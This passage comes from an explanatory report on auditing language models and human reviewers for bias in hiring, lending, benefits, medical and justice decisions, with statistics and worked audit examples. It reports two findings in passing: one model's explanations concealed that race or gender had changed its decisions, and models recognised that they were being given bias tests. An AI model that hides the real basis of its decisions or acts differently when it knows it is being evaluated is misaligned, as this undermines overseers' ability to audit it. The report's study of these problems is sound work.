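| Rejected with A name | 6 | 86 | 92 |
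| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

The model recommends 54% of the applications under A names and 48% under B names. The six-point gap comes entirely from the 24 applications where the answer changed with the name. Of these, 18 succeeded only with an A name and six only with a B name. If names made no difference, each of the 24 would be equally likely to succeed only with an A name or only with a B name, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time (McNemar's test).

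Pairing makes a small sample more informative. The margin of error on the gap is about 4.7 points here, but it would have been 9.8 points if the auditor had compared 200 people from group A with 200 different people from group B. With that wider margin, a six-point gap could easily be due to chance.

### Answers that change without a reason

A language model usually picks each word with some randomness, so it can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Turning the randomness down to zero doesn't always stop this. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an audit in which a medical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of cases when researchers reran the same prompt. For decisions about controlled drugs, the figure was 17.9%.

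An auditor should therefore also measure how often answers change on a rerun with the same name. *Instability Floors* (2026) calls this rate the instability floor. If 20 of the 200 applications above got a different answer on such a rerun, most of the 24 changes between names were probably noise too, although noise alone would rarely split them 18 to 6.

Names can affect a model's answers even when the rate of change is close to the floor, as *Instability Floors* also warns. Suppose a model recommends an application 50% of the time under one name and 60% under another. Two runs with the first name disagree 50% of the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5), and two runs with the second disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the average floor is 49%. A run with one name and a run with the other disagree 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). The ten-point gap raises the rate of change by only one point,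 because the increase is the square of the gap (0.1² = 0.01). Auditors should report the size and direction of the gap as well as how often answers change.

### What a name signals

A name can suggest someone's education, income and citizenship as well as their race. If an audit uses one name per racial group, and the name chosen to suggest a Black person also suggests a low income, auditors cannot tell whether the model responded to race or income. Using several names averages out the associations specific to any one name, but it does not remove an association with class that most of the names share.

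An audit may also find no gap because the model did not recognise the group a résumé was meant to indicate. Keita and colleagues gave each résumé a name, pronouns and a line about memberships and languages, then asked four models to identify the applicant's group. The models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants as intended at least 98.5% of the time, but Native American applicants only 48% of the time and White applicants only 8%. Otherwise, they mostly answered that they could not tell.

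*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues for the same demographic group led to different average outcomes, so the cues are not interchangeable. Tests that use American names and racial categories may also reveal little about bias in other countries. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a study of hiring in India, cites one experiment in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often and another that showed no significant effect of caste, gender or region.

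### Why a quiz says little about a decision

One way to test a language model for bias is to ask it a standard set of questions. In the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), each question follows a short story about two people from different groups. One story might say that a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old both rang an IT helpdesk, then ask which of them had forgotten a password. The story does not contain the answer, so the model should say that it can't tell. A model that picks the older caller has relied on a stereotype. A second version of the story includes the answer, to check that the model will give it even if it goes against the stereotype.

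A model can do well on some bias benchmarks by learning to answer "can't tell", which is rarely an option in decision support. Employers ask the model for a score or a yes or no, and bias shows up as a small shift in its answers across many applications, with no single answer plainly wrong. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of three tasks in which bias was negligible in benchmark answers and most pronounced in advice on salary negotiation.

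### Early tests of simulated decisions

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, a model from their own company, Anthropic. A language model wrote questions about 70 simulated decisions, including job offers, loans, parole and organ transplants, and "yes" always favoured the person being considered. The researchers varied the person's age, gender and race to produce 9,450 versions, and ran a second set in which names signalled race and gender.

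The study's discrimination score is the difference in the log odds of "yes" compared with a 60-year-old White man. The log odds are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes". A score of 0 means no difference. A score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%, but a 90% chance only to 96%, so the same score can reflect gaps of very different sizes.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and it disadvantaged people over 60. The racial effects were smaller when the prompt gave only names, and the effect for Black people was then not statistically significant. Adding a sentence to the prompt, such as one saying that discrimination is illegal, removed most of the differences.

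The first résumé audits, mostly from 2024, gave less consistent results. In one that Keita and colleagues review, models that wrote hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, but acceptance rates varied across 820 versions of the prompt. In another, three models that match résumés to jobs favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. In a 2025 audit of about 361,000 résumés, a GPT model instead gave women higher scores, but it gave Black men lower ones.

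### Adding a real employer

Tamkin's result suggested that a one-sentence anti-bias instruction in the prompt might be enough to correct bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still worked in conditions closer to real hiring. They took 111 IT résumés, varied the applicant's race and gender, and included one of four anti-bias instructions in every prompt.

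With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added an employer's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the employer was Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each showed a racial gap of six to nine percentage points in interview rates. For Mistral Small 24B, which anyone can download, the gap rose from two points to 11. The largest gap in any test was 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black people over White people and women over men.

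Meta's page includes language about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might explain the direction of the gaps. But the gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted those phrases, so the cause remains unclear. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or gender changed. None of its explanations mentioned race or gender, so an employer that reviewed only the explanations would have found no sign of bias.

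The study covered one occupation and left out detailed job descriptions, so the gaps may differ in size at other employers. It is still good evidence that finding no bias with a simple prompt does not show how a model will behave in an employer's own system.

### Summaries of care records

A language model can influence who gets help even when it makes no recommendation. Social workers in England may have decades of notes on a person, and councils have begun using language models to summarise them. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested four models on 617 real records of older people from a London council, each paired with a copy in which the person's gender was swapped. The models summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

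Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women. Google's Gemma did.

| Word or theme in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The men's summaries contained about one extra physical health term for every five or six summaries. This average difference is small, but individual omissions could matter. In one pair, Gemma's summary for a man listed treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while its summary for a woman with the same record referred to "subsequent health complications". The models almost never invented diagnoses (18 cases in all the summaries), so the differences came mainly from omissions in the women's summaries.

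Testing tone alone would have wrongly suggested bias against men, because Gemma's summaries of men were more negative. Councils allocate care by need, so a blunt account of someone's problems may help them get it. Rickman did not observe any care decisions, and the records were no longer than 500 words, much shorter than a full case history.

Other summaries vary without consistently disadvantaging one group. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated 982,656 résumé summaries with four models, changing only the applicant's name. The factual sentences stayed much the same, but the closing sentence, which assessed how well the applicant fitted the job, varied more, especially in a small share of extreme cases. When another language model made hiring decisions from the summaries, these differences made its decisions less stable. An audit of group averages would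 miss this variation, although an applicant who gets a lukewarm summary because of their name still has grounds for complaint.

### Audits published in 2026

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest comparison across generations of models. It tested whether 14 models would advance applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of applicants with distinctively Black and White names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

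Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected an old bias and then moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit that pattern. They favoured White names in 2023 and Black names in 2024, and showed no significant gap in 2026. But the study includes only one model from 2023, and in Tamkin's tests Claude 2.0, from the same year, already favoured people who were not White.

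Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested the most current models in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests to three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two with downloadable weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3), asking them to judge job applications, credit files and emergency patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval ruled out a gap of more than about half a point.

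This result is reassuring about names in simple prompts, but the study used only 12 basic profiles in each field and included no details about a real employer. It does not show whether the gaps Karvonen and Marks found have disappeared.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the order of candidates mattered at least as much as their race. The first candidate on a list gained 0.11 places in the ranking. The models always ranked identical applications under four different names as equal, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Ranking identical applications therefore reveals little, and the researchers got usable results only by mixing applications of different quality.

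Some audits of other decisions found much larger gaps, while others found none. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real American mortgage applications and changed the neighbourhood in each from one with many minority residents to a mostly White one with a similar relative income. The prompt gave the neighbourhood's minority share but not the applicant's race. Three of four small, freely available models refused the minority-neighbourhood version more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% when the same applicants were placed in White neighbourhoods.

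The fourth model, Mistral-7B, made nearly equal decisions, but when it refused both versions of an application, it tended to list more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood. A check of approvals alone would have missed this difference, and an applicant with more reasons to address may find it harder to reapply.

Young and Matthews tested 17 models for bias in pain treatment, where human doctors have a poor record. In one emergency department study they cite, 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores got an opioid. In the larger of their own two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons between patients showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The results for pain ratings were precise, but the smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 points in opioid decisions. The choice of model and settings mattered far more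 than the patient's identity. Depending on that choice, the same White man got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Decision | What signalled the group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 70 simulated decisions | Stated group or name | Favoured women and people who were not White, disadvantaged over-60s |
| Karvonen and Marks | Interview, with employer details | Mostly name or stated group | Favoured Black people and women, by up to 12 points |
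| Gao and colleagues | Phone interview | Name | Favoured White names in 2023, later Black names or neither |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Hiring, lending, emergency care | Name | No significant gap |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Name, pronouns and wording | Favoured men, by 1.0% to 2.8% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Mortgage | Neighbourhood's minority share | Disadvantaged minority neighbourhoods, by up to 20.6 points |
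| Young and Matthews | Pain treatment | Stated group or name | No significant gap |

Differences between models explain only part of the disagreement. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black applicants more than any other model Gao and colleagues tested, but it had the largest gaps against minority neighbourhoods in the mortgage study. A deployer cannot assume that a model that favours a group in one task will favour it in another.

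This may be because developers have trained models to be more careful about obvious signs of race, such as a distinctive name, than about statistics that correlate with race. The mortgage prompt also encourages the model to use the minority share by listing it next to income and debt, as if it were a normal reason to refuse a loan.

Test results also depend on the question, because a yes-or-no decision hides small differences in how favourably a model rates two applicants, while a salary estimate reveals them. Keita and colleagues had five models, most of them a few years old, estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. On average, all five estimated higher salaries for the male versions. The difference was $899 when GPT-4o-mini played the role of an ordinary recruiter.

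Part of that gap came from wording, because the researchers had described the men with words like "decisive" and the women with words like "empathetic". In a smaller test with identical wording, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models playing a recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Men and women may also describe themselves differently in real applications, so wording can put women at a disadvantage even if the employer hides their names.

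People may also disagree about whether a gap in favour of Black applicants is wrong. It could partly offset discrimination by human employers, which Gao and colleagues put at 1.6 points within the same employer. They reject this defence and argue that a screener that favours either group fails to treat people equally. An employer that relied on this argument would also be in a weak legal position, since Title VII protects White applicants too, and the model has no information about whether a particular applicant has faced discrimination.

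### What developers publish

Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, about seven of which cover bias and integrity. That section lists three tests: political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. Anthropic listed the same three in a June card.

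None of them is a paired test of decisions about people, so an employer cannot learn from the list whether the model would score two identical applicants alike. This omission is understandable, because a developer does not know what prompts, files or thresholds its customers will use. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues against setting a fixed standard, such as an impact ratio of 0.80, for a model with so many possible uses. It recommends that developers disclose more about their systems and test them under varied designs, so that others can judge a particular use later.

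But developers could report more in these cards. Anthropic's researchers tested 70 decisions in 2023 and published the questions, so the company could ask each new model the same questions and report the results. A deployer would still have to run a paired test with its own prompt and files, and repeat it whenever the vendor changes the model.

### Political slant

In American politics, "bias" in a language model often means that it leans towards one political side. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles: truthfulness, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. The order's main example of a slant to avoid is diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into contracts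 and to ask vendors for documents about their models.

AI companies now have a commercial reason to show that their models are neutral, as Fortune (2025) points out. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of whether models engage equally well with opposing political views. The company ran thousands of prompts on six models. The scores included 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

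Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both a tested model and the grader, so Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 grading instead. The two models' grades differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Whether such a failure counts as bias depends on the definition, and the choice of grader changed the score of a competitor's model.

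OpenAI designed its own test of 500 prompts and reported that GPT-5 had about 30% less political bias than earlier models, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. Fox News reports that OpenAI also used an automated system to measure this bias. OpenAI calls political bias an open research problem. The industry has no agreed definition of it, so scores from companies' own tests are not comparable.

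The order has the same difficulty, with higher stakes for vendors. The government has good reason not to buy software that steers officials or the public towards a party. But someone has to decide which answers are neutral, and an administration that cites only its opponents' ideas as an example of slant is not a neutral judge. A vendor might respond by making its model say as little as possible on contested subjects, which would make the model less useful but no fairer.

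Even a sound test of political neutrality would not show whether a benefit office's model treats claimants alike. A model could present both sides of the immigration debate equally well and still leave more out of its summaries of migrants' claims than of other people's.

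## Do human reviewers correct biased advice?

A summary that omits part of a migrant's claim does little harm if the official notices and goes back to the file. Organisations often rely on such corrections and name the human decision as their main safeguard against bias. In a survey cited by University of Washington (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they never reject applicants without human review. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight to limit risks to fundamental rights (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

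### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the benefit office's model advises an official to refuse a claim because the claimant's stated income doesn't match a tax record. To correct a mistake, the official needs information that the model lacks, such as an employer's letter explaining the mismatch. The official also needs time to read the letter and the authority to reject the advice. The official must not share the model's bias either, because an official who is too suspicious of migrants will see nothing wrong with advice that is biased against them.

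Human reviewers can use AI advice badly. Automation bias means accepting advice too readily, either by failing to notice an error or by following the advice despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice that is right. Selective adherence means following advice more often when it fits a stereotype, for example accepting a warning about a migrant but questioning the same warning about someone else.

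### Risk scores and race

Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 Americans online for *Disparate Interactions* and asked each to estimate the risk that 25 defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. The profiles came from real defendants whom courts had released, so the researchers knew whether each had broken the terms. All participants saw the defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal record. Some, chosen at random, also saw a risk score from a model similar to those courts use.

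People who saw the score did better than people who didn't, but worse than the model alone. When estimates of at least 50% were counted as flags, the false positive rate was 17.7% for people without the score, 14.8% for people with it and 10.1% for the model. Participants also adjusted the score in different directions for Black and White defendants.

| Participant's estimate | Black defendants | White defendants |
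|---|---|---|
| Higher than the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Same as the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Lower than the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

Race had no significant association with how participants changed their estimates once the researchers accounted for other details. Participants raised their estimates for people with more arrests and convictions, which the model had already counted. Black defendants had longer records on average, so this double-counting affected them more.

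Green and Chen also measured how far the score moved people from the estimate they would otherwise have made:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)

If people who don't see the score estimate 40%, and people who see a score of 60% estimate 54%, the score has moved estimates 14 of the 20 points towards it, so its influence is 0.7. Scores higher than the unaided estimate, which are worse for the defendant, had more influence for Black defendants (0.68) than for White defendants (0.54). Lower scores had an influence of about 0.6 for both.

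The effect on the average estimate was small, with participants ending up 2.4 percentage points above the score for Black defendants and 0.2 points below it for White defendants. For both races, seeing the score also closed about 39% of the gap in false positive rates between unaided people and the model. The experiment therefore gives good reason to check how people use accurate scores, but little reason to hide them. The participants were not acting as judges, and their answers did not affect whether anyone was jailed.

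More accurate predictions may not lead to better decisions. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that officials have to balance risk against other aims, and that a risk score could make them give risk too much weight.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested automation bias and selective adherence separately. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, since participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. But participants may not have examined either kind of advice carefully.

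In a second experiment, the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from software or a person. This selective adherence did not appear in a further experiment with Dutch civil servants, which took place soon after the childcare benefits affair. The affair may have made officials more careful, so the result may not apply at other times or in other countries.

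In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers were more likely to trust and follow recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. An officer with good judgement might therefore reject a faulty recommendation, but a fair system would do little to change a prejudiced officer's mind.

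### Professionals in Italy and Germany

Gaudeul and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran one of the largest experiments with professionals. In 2023 they asked 1,411 people working in human resources or banking to choose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

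The researchers randomly assigned each professional to work with no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

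People followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as much as the fair one. They favoured women without AI, neither gender with the fair AI, and men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Yet participants did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's account of the project, says overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Even a small average influence can change which group is favoured, so a low rate of agreement with a biased model does not prove that reviewers have removed its bias.

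In a study by Gaudeul and colleagues, personal preferences influenced people's choices by about the same amount whether they had the fair AI, the other AI or no AI. This suggests that the AI neither reduced nor worsened existing prejudices, which is a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences.

In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted better guidance on when to override advice, and feedback on whether past decisions had been right, without which reviewers have little chance of improving.

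### Biased hiring recommendations

People followed advice much more closely in an American experiment with 528 participants recruited online, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). Participants had four minutes to pick three of five CVs for each vacancy. Four of the candidates were qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant picked that one.

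The AI's recommendations were simulated. In the moderate condition that favoured White candidates, they copied the bias of three real language models. The figures below are for high-status jobs.

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people picked mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% |
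| Strongly favour White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favour other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Strongly favour other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Wilson told the university that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious", but the table suggests that they did little to resist even obvious bias. People who called the recommendations poor or unimportant were still influenced by them in some conditions. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

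In the trials that counted, people picked three of the four qualified candidates, so the 90% figure is not the share of chosen candidates who were White. When the AI strongly favoured White candidates, about 95% of White candidates and 55% of the others advanced. The impact ratio was therefore about 0.58, well below the four-fifths threshold.

The design made the advice unusually easy to follow. The researchers had chosen CVs of similar quality, so participants had little else to base their choice on, and they were paid the same whoever they picked. The experiment shows that biased advice can decide close cases, but not that people would follow it if that meant rejecting a clearly better candidate.

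### Evidence from real decisions

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised experiment with judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score. The order in which cases entered the system determined whether the judge saw the score. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation that came with it. In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and defence lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

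Preliminary results showed that giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The score may have widened an existing gap between men and women, but there was little sign that it changed racial differences. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that judges' decisions often differed from the recommendation whether or not they had seen it, and that seeing it did not significantly improve their decisions about cash bail. The trial covered one county, so its results may not apply to courts where judges have less information or different habits.

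Kentucky's experience also suggests that judges do not automatically follow a tool's recommendations. After the state made risk assessments compulsory in 2011, the tool recommended immediate release without a payment for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back, according to a study that Green and Chen cite. That study found no effect on racial disparities, but another, which they cite in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), found that judges' use of the tool increased them.

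The most encouraging evidence comes from staff who screen calls about child maltreatment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) examined cases in which the screening tool had displayed incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with what the caller had reported. However, a technical error that conflicts with the details of a call is probably easier to spot than a bias that makes every score in one group slightly too high.

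New results may help settle how judges use scores. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a second randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in Utah. Its analysis includes the text of police affidavits, which should help researchers separate the score's effect from that of other information about the arrest.

### Why the findings conflict

| Study | Who decided | How people used the advice |
|---|---|---|
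| Green and Chen (2019) | Members of the public | Followed it partly, and raised it more often for Black defendants |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Participants in two experiments, then civil servants | Selective adherence in the second experiment, but not among civil servants |
| Selten and colleagues | Police officers | Followed it when it matched their intuition |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals | Often ignored it, but it still shifted discrimination |
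| Wilson and colleagues | Members of the public | Followed it closely, including when it was biased |
| Imai and colleagues | Judges | Little overall change in decisions |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child welfare staff | Followed it less when the score was wrong |

Professionals seem less inclined than the public to follow advice blindly. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of a public sample of 1,592 followed incorrect advice, compared with 3.9% of cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. Cadets are still in training, and a military academy selects unusual people, so they may not be representative of professionals in general.

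The tasks also differed. Wilson's participants compared similar CVs under time pressure, while Gaudeul's had just stated their own preferences and saw applicants with different incomes, ages and interview scores. People probably rely on advice more when they have no strong view of their own. If so, reviewers will correct biased advice least in borderline cases, where a small bias in a score is most likely to change the result.

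The researchers disagree most about whether overrides help. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that people usually misjudge when to depart from advice, and that judges' departures tend to make decisions worse. Human discretion can then add bias instead of removing it. De-Arteaga's results are an exception, probably because staff had relevant information that the tool lacked. An organisation that wants to rely on human review should be able to say what relevant information its reviewers have that the model lacks.

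### Hiding the score

Hiding the score, as DWP does, prevents staff from treating a score of 0.9 as proof of fraud. But if they know a model picked the case, they may still expect to find something wrong.

No experiment described here isolates the effect of hiding a score from staff who know that a model referred the case, so the nearest comparison is with groups that received no advice. Without recommendations, Wilson's participants picked White and other candidates about equally often, so withholding biased advice would have removed most of the disparity. Green and Chen's participants made more false-positive errors without the score. Hiding a score is therefore most useful when the model selects cases for review and the reviewer can establish the facts from documents, and harder to justify when the decision itself depends on a prediction.

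### Mixing in random cases

Reviewers can infer less from a referral if they also receive cases that the model did not flag, and the effect grows with the share of unflagged cases. Suppose the benefit office adds 60 unflagged claims to the 240 that its model flagged. Staff who assume that the model flagged every claim would still be right 80% of the time. Adding 240 unflagged claims instead would lower this to 50%, but about 227 honest claimants would go through a check that they would otherwise have avoided.

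Even a small random sample helps the office check its reviewers. Only about three of the 60 unflagged claims should be invalid, so if staff refuse 15, they are probably too strict. The office can run the same comparison for each group. There is little direct evidence that mixing in random cases makes reviewers less biased, so the better-supported reason to do it is the data it produces.

### Requiring a reason

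According to research summarised in *Computer Says No* (2021), people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and use more information, which reduces automation bias. This indirectly supports requiring reviewers to give reasons. Reviewers may well take more care if they expect a colleague to read their explanation, but probably not if they just pick "evidence reviewed" from a menu.

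The rule should require written reasons for agreeing with the model as well as for overriding it. If staff have to write a paragraph only when they override it, agreeing becomes the quickest way to clear a queue. The system's explanations do not replace the reviewer's own reasons. Explanations made no difference to the Dutch police officers' trust, and Gaudeul's participants followed the discriminatory AI even though the screen showed that gender counted towards the grade.

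### Deciding before seeing the advice

A reviewer can also record a provisional decision before seeing the advice, then revise that decision afterwards. Green and Chen included this arrangement in their follow-up experiment, which tested several ways of presenting risk scores for pretrial release and lending. Almost every arrangement made predictions more accurate than having no score. None removed racial bias from the way people used the scores, and people did not rely on the score more when it was more accurate.

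Deciding first takes longer because the reviewer has to examine every file before getting any help. The main benefit is that the organisation can see what the advice changed. Its records will show whether officials often switch from paying to refusing after seeing the advice, and whether they do so mainly for one group.

The evidence that training helps is weak so far. Some of Wilson's participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before choosing candidates. Their choices shifted by about 13% away from common stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

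### Auditing the reviewer and the model together

An audit of the model alone would miss any bias that reviewers add or remove. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that audits of anti-fraud systems should cover how staff use the systems as well as whether the model is accurate. To do this, an organisation has to record the model's advice, the final decision and the group of the person being assessed for every case.

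Suppose the benefit office's model advises staff whether to pay each claim, and staff can override it in either direction.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model advises refusal | 200 | 300 |
| Official pays anyway | 60 (30%) | 60 (20%) |
| Model advises payment | 800 | 700 |
| Official refuses anyway | 40 (5%) | 56 (8%) |
| Final refusals | 180 | 296 |

The model advises refusal 1.5 times as often for group B as for group A, but officials refuse group B 1.64 times as often. If officials had overridden advice about group B at the same rates as advice about group A, they would have refused 245 of group B's claims, 51 fewer than they did, and the ratio would have been 1.36.

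The auditor should give a confidence interval here too. Officials overrode advice to refuse 10 percentage points less often for group B, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 18 points. An office with a tenth as many cases could not tell this difference from chance. It would have to combine several months of data, which might hide differences between officials.

Comparing override rates between groups does not prove whether reviewers are biased or fair, because the model may make mistakes more often in one group. Suppose 60 of the model's 200 refusals in group A are wrong, and 120 of its 300 refusals in group B. Officials who caught every mistake would override 30% of refusals in group A and 40% in group B. If they overrode 30% in both, at least 30 people in group B would wrongly lose their benefit. The auditor therefore needs independent second decisions on a sample of cases, made without the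 model's advice. The sample should include cases where the official agreed with the model, because automation bias would appear there.

The office also cannot tell from override rates how the advice affected decisions, because an official who agrees with the model might have made the same decision alone. It can find out by withholding the advice from a random selection of cases, as in Dane County. Suppose officials refuse 17% of group A and 20% of group B without advice, compared with 18% and 29.6% with it. The advice then widens the gap between the groups from 3 to 11.6 percentage points, an increase of 8.6 points despite human review.

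## What can be changed once bias is found, and at what cost?

If the benefit office learns that its model's advice widens the gap between two groups, telling officials to be more careful probably won't close it. The office can instead change any part of the system, from its purpose to its final cut-off, or stop using it. Changing the purpose or the training addresses more of the causes of bias, but requires access that an organisation may not have if it bought the software.

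| Change | Access needed | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose or label | Control over the design, records of a better outcome | Little, since everyone faces the same rule |
| Weights on the training data | Training data with group membership, ability to retrain | Possible positive discrimination |
| Fairness constraint in training | The same, plus the training code | Possible positive discrimination |
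| A threshold for each group | Scores, and each person's group at the time of the decision | Direct discrimination |
| A choice among equally accurate models | Ability to train many models, group data for testing | Unclear how much cost an organisation must accept |
| Instructions to a language model, or edits to it | The prompt, or the model's internal numbers | Direct discrimination if the change favours a group |
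| Withdrawal | The right to end the contract | The replacement may discriminate too |

### Changing the purpose or the label

When a bad label causes the disparity, a better label removes it, as it largely did for the American software that picked patients for extra care. A better label requires records of something closer to what the organisation cares about. To predict only deliberate fraud, for example, Rotterdam would have had to start recording whether people meant to cheat, then wait for new data.

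An organisation can also change what it uses an algorithm to find. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam on its AI systems, asked why the city didn't build one to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. If that algorithm made a mistake, someone would get an unnecessary letter instead of being investigated. But it would not find incorrect applications, so the city would still need a way to choose which applications to check.

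### Changing the data or the training

Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others in training. Suppose a city investigated 600 Western nationals and found a problem in 240 cases (40%). It also investigated 400 non-Western nationals and found a problem in 240 cases (60%). Overall, 48% of cases had a problem. Developers divide this overall share by each group's share to get the weight for cases with a problem (0.48 ÷ 0.40 = 1.2 for Western nationals). They do the same for cases without a problem, using the shares of cases without one.

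| | Western nationals | Non-Western nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Problem found | 240 × 1.2 = 288 | 240 × 0.8 = 192 |
| No problem found | 360 × 0.867 = 312 | 160 × 1.3 = 208 |
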